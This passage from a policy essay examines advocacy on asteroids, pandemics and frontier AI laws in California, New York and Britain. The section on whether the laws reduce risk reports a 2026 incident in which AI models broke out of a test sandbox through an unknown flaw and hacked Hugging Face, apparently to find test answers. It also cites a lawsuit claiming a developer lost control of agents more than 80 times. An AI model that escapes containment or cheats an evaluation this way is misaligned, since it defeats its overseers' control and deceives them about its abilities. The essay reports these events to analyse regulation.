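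The 50 percent is a guess, and it may be generous. In 2022 DART hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and changed its speed by a little under three millimetres per second. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times the volume, so the same impact would shift its position by only about ten kilometres over ten years. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres. Deflecting an asteroid that size would take hundreds of DARTs, a much earlier start or a nuclear explosive, which nobody has tested for this purpose. Even for smaller asteroids, no spacecraft is ready to launch.

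Most impacts by asteroids of one or two kilometres would also leave survivors. If one in twenty would end humanity, the cost of the search rises to about $1.5 billion per basis point of existential risk. Shulman and Thornley's package, on their cautious estimate, costs $40 billion per basis point for a wider class of catastrophes. The asteroid search still looks cheaper, but most of its advantage is gone. If NEO Surveyor finds half of the remaining large asteroids, it will lower the estimated chance of an impact by 0.04 basis points for $1.2 billion, or about $29 billion per basis point, so the case for building it depends on finding smaller objects.

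### An easy case

Meeting the first goal cost less than building many road bridges. NASA could report its progress as a single percentage, so Congress could see whether the funding was producing results. No company lobbied against the search, because none profits from asteroids going undiscovered, and astronomers welcomed the telescope time. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad bipartisan support at a House hearing in 2025.

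The public also supported the search. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA, and 12 percent said the same of sending astronauts back to the Moon. NASA spends more than twenty times as much on human exploration as on planetary defence.

The case is strong evidence against the futility claim. Morrison, Shoemaker, Brown and a few others turned a scientific hypothesis into a government programme, and the programme answered the question they had asked. But it took 31 years after the Alvarez paper to find 90 percent of the large asteroids, even though hardly anyone opposed the search. Advocates who face an industry's lobbyists, or who cannot measure their progress, should expect a harder time. They should also treat a new law as a partial success at most until an appropriations committee has funded it.

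Advocates for reducing the risks from engineered pandemics and AI may have one advantage over the asteroid scientists. Legislators can easily put off a danger of 1 in 6,000 per century for another year. Ord's estimates for pandemics and AI are hundreds of times higher, so a legislator who believes them has much less reason to wait.

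## Pandemics: the push for preparedness money and Carrick Flynn's campaign

By the summer of 2021 COVID-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans, so people seeking money to prevent the next pandemic didn't have to convince Congress that the threat was real. They had a better opportunity than the asteroid scientists ever had, but they got very little money. Part of the reason is that voters seem to reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

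### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on natural disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes. They compared federal spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. After controlling for each county's usual leanings and the national swing in each election, they estimated whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more over the previous three years.

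Relief spending won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote took roughly $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending, such as on flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, and the data were good enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief.

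Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what this imbalance costs. Counties that had received 1 percent more preparedness money over the previous two presidential terms suffered about 0.105 percent less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so an extra $6.7 million in preparedness money saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Adding the smaller savings in later terms brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

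That figure is quite uncertain, with the study's margin of error running from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next one would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even $3 would be a good return.

Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris did not, so voters may be responding more to the payment than to the relief itself. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the study could not show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that was paid to them directly. This is discouraging for pandemic policy, since keeping a vaccine factory ready for an emergency doesn't involve paying individual voters.

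The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the wider conclusion. It draws on a 2022 paper arguing that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Both findings could be true, because people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. And if legislators underestimate public support, they will neglect preparedness even when voters want it.

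In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) expects the problem to be worse for rare, extreme risks. People who overfish a lake can watch the catch shrink and agree on limits, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener thinks people neglect such risks because they judge danger by the examples they can remember and become numb as the number of possible deaths grows. The law doesn't help much either, because the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts.

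In 2021 everyone could remember a pandemic, but public concern after a disaster may fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 percent called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording alone to explain.

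### The White House plan and its lobbyists

President Biden first asked for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of a spending bill that became known as Build Back Better. In September 2021 the White House published a fuller plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*. Its goal was to design, test and approve a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of detecting the threat, compared with 314 days for COVID-19. The plan also covered early warning, protective equipment and laboratory safety, and included accidents and deliberate attacks among the dangers.

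In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, put the plan's cost at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The economic case for the plan was based on the damage from COVID-19, which had cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness. If a similar pandemic struck every 20 years, the average cost would be $800 billion a year, so the plan would pay for itself by preventing a little over 1 percent of the damage. If one struck once a century, the plan would have to prevent about 4 to 6 percent.

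Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied Congress for the money. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former trader and congressional aide, had founded the group during the pandemic. His brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was its main funder. The group advertised in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes the bill needed. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried* reports that the group hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying in 2022.

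The brothers preferred to work quietly. Harris, who interviewed them for the American Prospect in September 2021, reported that Sam feared gridlock if the issue became political. Thirty billion dollars was less than 1 percent of the $3.5 trillion bill, and the hope was that it could pass without much notice. This is close to Hanson's advice to pull the rope sideways. But Harris also saw the danger that an item with no popular following would be among the first cut if the bill had to shrink. Cutting a benefit for retired people would have angered their lobby, AARP, but no group of that size backed pandemic preparedness.

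The group also had a political action committee that gave directly to candidates, which worried readers of its fundraising post, *Guarding Against Pandemics*. The group called itself non-partisan, but it collected money through ActBlue, a service for Democratic campaigns, and its first candidates were Democrats. One reader warned that it looked like a front for the party. Someone who worked with the group replied that a small lobby has to concentrate on whoever is writing the bill, and in 2021 that was the Democrats. They were using reconciliation, a procedure that let them pass the bill without any Republican votes in the Senate. The reply makes sense for that one bill, but a programme meant to last ten years would need support from both parties.

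### What Congress passed

The bill shrank from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reported that about $10 billion was left for preparedness. Of that, $7 billion was for general public health, such as new computer systems and more staff for health departments, and only about $3 billion was for needs such as vaccines, treatments and better laboratories. A coalition that included Guarding Against Pandemics asked the Senate for at least $16 billion, according to the Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion*. Manchin came out against the whole bill in December 2021, and the Senate never passed it. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 left out the preparedness money.

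| Date | Proposal or law | Money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | First White House request | $30 billion |
| September 2021 | White House plan | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years, with at least $15 billion in the first bill |
| Late 2021 | Build Back Better in Congress | About $10 billion |
| March 2022 | President's budget request | $88.2 billion over five years |
| December 2022 | Year-end spending law | No major new funding |
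| March 2023 | President's budget request | $20 billion over five years |

The $88.2 billion request, described by the White House budget office (OMB, 2023), came on top of about $11 billion for existing biodefence work. That December, Congress passed a set of pandemic measures in the year-end spending law. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) noted modest increases for public health and disease surveillance, but no major new money for preparedness. As with the asteroid law of 2005, Congress set goals without paying for most of them. The following March, Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023) put the president's request at $20 billion.

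Two second-hand accounts suggest why the money was so easy to cut. A former official who had dealt with Congress on the bill reportedly said that the White House could not fight for the money effectively because voters weren't asking for it. One listener recalled Gabe Bankman-Fried saying in a talk that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three issues and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness. Both accounts fit Healy and Malhotra's findings, and they suggest that lobbyists using the quiet strategy could get the item into the bill but could not make anyone afraid to remove it.

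Nunn–Lugar had passed without public demand, but it took its money from an existing defence budget. The pandemic plan needed new money and had to compete with child care and health benefits. Lobbying for it was probably still worth trying. Suppose the lobbying cost $5 million and raised the chance of a $30 billion programme by one percentage point. It would then have added $300 million in expected public spending, or $60 for every dollar spent on lobbying. Nobody knows whether the lobbying raised the chance that much, and the plan's defeat doesn't settle the question.

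The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (March 2022) warned that public support for preparedness spending was probably at its peak and would fade with the memory of COVID-19. One response was to try to elect someone who would keep asking for the money.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Oregon gained a seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census, so its new 6th district had no incumbent. Carrick Flynn, a lawyer who had grown up in the state, ran in the district's Democratic primary in May 2022. He had worked on pandemic preparedness and AI policy and had many supporters in the effective altruism movement.

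Flynn's supporters argued that his campaign needed small donors' money more than research groups did. Wealthy donors could already fund most promising research groups, but they could give a candidate only $2,900 per election. Candidates also pay lower advertising rates than outside groups. No member of Congress had made long-term risks a priority, so the first to do so might make a large difference by introducing bills.

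The weakest step in the argument was the claim that donations would help win the election. One sceptic cited research finding that extra spending has roughly no effect on congressional elections, and others responded with the canvassing trials that Green and Gerber reviewed. Winning also would not guarantee a change in policy, since a new member can introduce a bill but needs hundreds of colleagues to pass it.

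Large donors got around the limit by giving to super PACs. Protect Our Future, which got much of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $11 million on the race, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). In the final days, it spent over $800,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. House Majority PAC, a super PAC linked to the Democratic leadership in the House, added nearly $1 million for Flynn. National super PACs spent more than $13 million in all.

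Salinas won easily. With about 92 percent of the vote counted, GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022) showed her with 36.6 percent and Flynn second of nine named candidates with 18.6 percent. The super PACs had spent a little over $1,000 for each of his 12,499 votes. Some people would have voted for him anyway, so each vote the money gained cost more. If he would otherwise have matched Teresa Alonso Leon, a state legislator who got 4,496 votes, the money brought him about 8,000 votes at $1,600 each. At that price he would have needed another $20 million to catch Salinas.

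The spending also became an issue in the race. Willamette Week called Flynn "crypto-backed" in a headline, and NBC News' *With House primary win in Oregon* reported that Latino Democrats had publicly clashed with House Majority PAC over its support for him. Salinas had the backing of the state's largest labour group and the Oregon League of Conservation Voters. In her victory statement, quoted in OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022), she credited a "grassroots campaign". She had campaigned on abortion rights, climate change and health costs. Two weeks before the vote, a leaked draft showed that the Supreme Court was preparing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. The leak made abortion more urgent for many Democrats and probably helped her.

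### Lessons from the defeat

One couple, who had not donated to a political campaign since college, gave to Flynn because of his work on pandemics. The husband later wrote that Flynn had not lost for lack of funding. His main lesson was to check early whether a candidate appeals to voters, using signs such as whether they have won local office before. He began giving to candidates again in 2025, starting with Alex Bores's run for Congress. He now plans to make political donations his main form of giving, because of the limits on direct contributions.

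The result supports the first part of his lesson. Flynn had far more money behind him than a newcomer could expect but got half as many votes as Salinas, so the money did not make up for weak local support. The advice to look for past victories is sensible but less certain, because Alonso Leon had also held state office and came seventh.

The outside money may have hurt Flynn, especially once the super PAC began attacking Salinas, a local politician, but he finished ahead of candidates with much stronger local records. The money may well have won him votes through name recognition and lost him others through resentment, and a single race can't separate these effects. Attacking Salinas carried a clear risk, because she went on to win the seat, and anyone lobbying for pandemic money would then have needed her vote.

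The race provides little evidence about whether small direct contributions work. Another $2,900 is unlikely to change much when a super PAC has already spent millions on advertising, but it could matter in a race that large donors have ignored. One defeat also cannot prove the futility claim. It is better evidence against campaigns in which national donors choose a candidate first and look for local supporters afterwards.

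### The collapse of FTX

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main funder, about six weeks before Congress voted on the year-end spending law. A year later a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations, among other things.

The collapse does not explain the earlier failures, because Flynn had lost six months before it and the push for $30 billion had already failed. Its effect on later efforts is harder to judge. The smaller budget request of 2023 could reflect the scandal, but Republicans had also just taken control of the House and memories of the pandemic were fading. The scandal certainly gave legislators a reason to avoid a group that Bankman-Fried had funded, even if they agreed with its aims.

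Relying on one donor was risky in any case. Several foundations supported the work on nuclear danger that led to Nunn–Lugar, so it could have survived the loss of one. A donor's disgrace also does more damage to a political campaign than to a laboratory, because lobbyists depend on being trusted, while a vaccine works no matter who paid for the research.

By the start of 2026 the federal government had turned against mRNA vaccines, one of the main tools in the 2021 plan. The plan had called them game-changing because they cut the time needed to design and test a vaccine. In August 2025 the health department announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the agency for which Guarding Against Pandemics had once sought an extra $2.5 billion. If Congress had approved that money in 2021, the same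 officials could have cancelled any projects it funded that were still running.

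## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

The pandemic campaigners wanted Congress to spend public money, while many AI safety advocates wanted binding rules for some of the richest companies in the world. Such rules are harder to get than funding. Congress had passed none, so the advocates turned to the states, starting with California, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

The laws they sought apply to "frontier models", the largest and most capable AI systems. Legislators identify these mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training on that scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

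### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut the model down, assess whether it could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the companies, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

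In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Chamber claimed afterwards that the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local (2026).

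The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. After amendments, the Assembly approved the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for a basic task. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

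### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Their final report, in June 2025, found growing evidence that AI could help with hacking or biological attacks, or escape its developers' control. Without endorsing a particular bill, it recommended that companies disclose how they manage such risks and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

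Wiener put these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 organisations in favour, including large unions, the University of California and the children's group Common Sense Media. The eight opponents were all business associations. The bill's supporters formed a much broader coalition than the one behind pandemic preparedness, which had no large membership group to defend it.

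The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the disclosure duties. The final Senate vote in September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish its assessment of those risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

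Like SB 1047, the new law covers only the largest models, so Newsom's main stated objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. He may have objected more to what SB 1047 would have required of companies. The expert report also gave him a reason to sign a narrower bill without seeming to reverse himself.

SB 1047 failed, but it seems to have helped SB 53. Newsom commissioned the experts as part of his response to SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Judging the 2024 campaign only by its result that September would miss this apparent benefit. Nobody knows whether California would have passed a disclosure law without the campaign, but it probably would have taken longer.

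SB 53 also came without money for enforcement, a weakness it shared with the asteroid law of 2005. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at a cost of about $2 million a year, and told legislators it could not pay for them from its existing budget.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, an assembly member who ran for Congress the following year, wrote the bill. The June text covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, these companies had to test whether a new model created an "unreasonable risk" of helping to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The text barred them from releasing a model that did.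 Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders promised to amend it. The amendments replaced the spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold, adopted several of California's definitions, and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

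| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
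| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing state agencies | New state office |

In both states, compromise removed the rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. A company can now release a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous, provided that it discloses the results and follows its own plan. The later laws do require more than SB 1047 in two ways. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the largest companies must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are useful because companies usually use the most capable models internally before the public can get them.

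Bores said New York now had the strongest AI transparency law in the country, but Illinois soon passed one that is arguably stronger. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits to similar disclosure rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Audits were one of the duties that California rejected in 2024.

### Attempts to override the states

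Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal rule on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, and that attempt failed too.

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has repeatedly argued. So in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act and declared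 that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Federal pressure may have influenced some states even without a new federal law. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. In May, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing to overturn Colorado's broader AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. The original law had other critics, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

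The most serious proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

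After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. By early December Congress had passed neither version, so the state laws stood. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

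Supporters of state laws have done better at stopping federal bills than at passing their own, which is usual in Congress because a bill can fail at many stages. But a federal law with six-monthly audits could do more than the state laws it replaced, so it would be a mistake for people worried about existential risk to oppose every form of pre-emption. The danger is that Congress will take away the states' powers and then let the federal duties lapse or go unenforced.

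### Innovation and the patchwork

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would drive AI development out of California. SB 53 has had no obvious effect like that. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the frontier laws target. This is decent evidence that disclosure rules don't deter investors, but weak evidence of how SB 1047 would have affected them, because its audits and release ban would have burdened developers more.

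The other main complaint is that companies will face 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting definitions create uncertainty and that small businesses suffer most. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption.

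The patchwork argument is fairly weak against the frontier laws. New York copied California's thresholds, which exempt small businesses from most of the duties, and California, New York and Illinois all define a serious incident in the same words. A company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois can meet the strictest version of each rule in all three states. The argument is stronger for the many other state AI laws, such as those on chatbots and age checks, where requirements can conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Schruers's example of laws that require services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do it.

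A better objection is that catastrophic risk is a national problem and state agencies lack the expertise to handle it. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom, still thinks federal regulation would be better. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, also wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But Congress has had years to pass a law and has not, so for now the alternative to state rules is no binding rules.

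### Whether the laws reduce risk

A disclosure law makes people safer only if a company reveals a problem, someone outside the company understands it, and that person gets the company to change what it is doing. If each step happened half the time, the law would correct one problem in eight.

An incident in July 2026 tested the first step. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part.

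On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, though SB 53 had not compelled it to. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered it arguable that the attack met each of these conditions, but much less clear that it met them all.

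New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected or dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. Officials could then judge how serious it was. At present, the company must judge that itself before it knows whether it has to report.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. But the bill might not have prevented the attack, since its audits would have started only in 2026 and an auditor could easily have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. Audits would probably have helped more after the attack. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they could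 examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers might have insisted on a broader investigation.

Critics also say that the laws mostly require what companies already do. SB 53's own sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 gets companies to disclose their intentions but not to prove that they can carry them out.

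SB 53 only partly fits the usual reply that a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise but has to obey a law. Under SB 53, a company writes its own plan and can weaken it later, though it must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a recent review by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 does make it riskier for a company to lie about following its plan, and it protects employees who expose a breach.

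There is little evidence so far that these laws have made companies behave more safely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That month OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180". OpenAI says it has also tightened its safeguards. But both changes followed the attack, so they are hard to credit to the law.

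California's main enforcement action uses older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, claiming it had misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been singled out over a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

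The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. The orders Bonta wants matter more because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If he wins, a general consumer-protection law will have changed a frontier developer's conduct more than SB 53 did in its first year.

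New York may do better at the later steps. Its new office can work with a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models independently, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. But neither the office nor the centre can stop a company from releasing a model. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul is considering whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms. This would restore one of the duties that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

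## Briefing lawmakers about AI risk in Britain and the United States

Wiener and Bores already wanted AI laws when they wrote their bills. Most legislators have never asked for one, and some advocates try to persuade them in private meetings. These advocates can measure their success at five stages: a meeting, a public statement, a bill, a law, and an effect on the risk. The early stages are the easiest to count, but they matter little unless the later ones follow.

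### ControlAI at Westminster

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians, none of whom it knew, to ask for meetings. At these meetings, its staff explained why some researchers think AI could cause human extinction, then asked the politician to sign a public statement.

The four-sentence statement notes that scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to honour it. Someone could also sign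 without believing that AI might cause extinction, since the first sentence only reports what other people have said.

An early account of the campaign gave 60 meetings and 20 signatures, or one signature for every three meetings. The meeting count is plausible for the spring of 2025, because ControlAI's Leticia García wrote on LessWrong that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May. The campaign passed 100 supporters that December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings, according to ControlAI's own figures, which lgonza cites in the Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still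 put the number of signatories at "more than 125".

Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings gives 78 percent, but that overstates how often meetings persuaded politicians to sign, because some signed by email or before the meeting began. ControlAI puts the rate at about 48.5 percent of meetings with people who were not already supporters. If all 160 meetings had been with such people, they would have produced about 78 signatures, so probably 40 or more politicians signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Nobody asked the politicians for their views beforehand or compared them with politicians ControlAI had not contacted, so even the 48.5 percent includes some who would have signed after reading a letter.

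Only 93 of the 125 lawmakers sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. The other 32 lawmakers sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have no vote on laws passed at Westminster.

About three of ControlAI's staff worked on winning over British parliamentarians, so the 125 signatures took roughly four person-years, or about seven working days per signature. lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to win over 192 MPs and 54 peers. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, but it had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported.

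Two members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the post, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed this. The larger problem is that a campaign's speed of recruitment is a poor guide to its results. Zero Hour's bill stalled in the Commons in January 2025, although about four times as many MPs backed it as back ControlAI. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign won the Climate Change Act of 2008 after 412 MPs had signed a motion for it. The campaign had at least 120 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

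### No frontier AI law yet

Besides signing the statement, ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have tried to change the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs sponsored it, about a quarter as many as had signed the statement.

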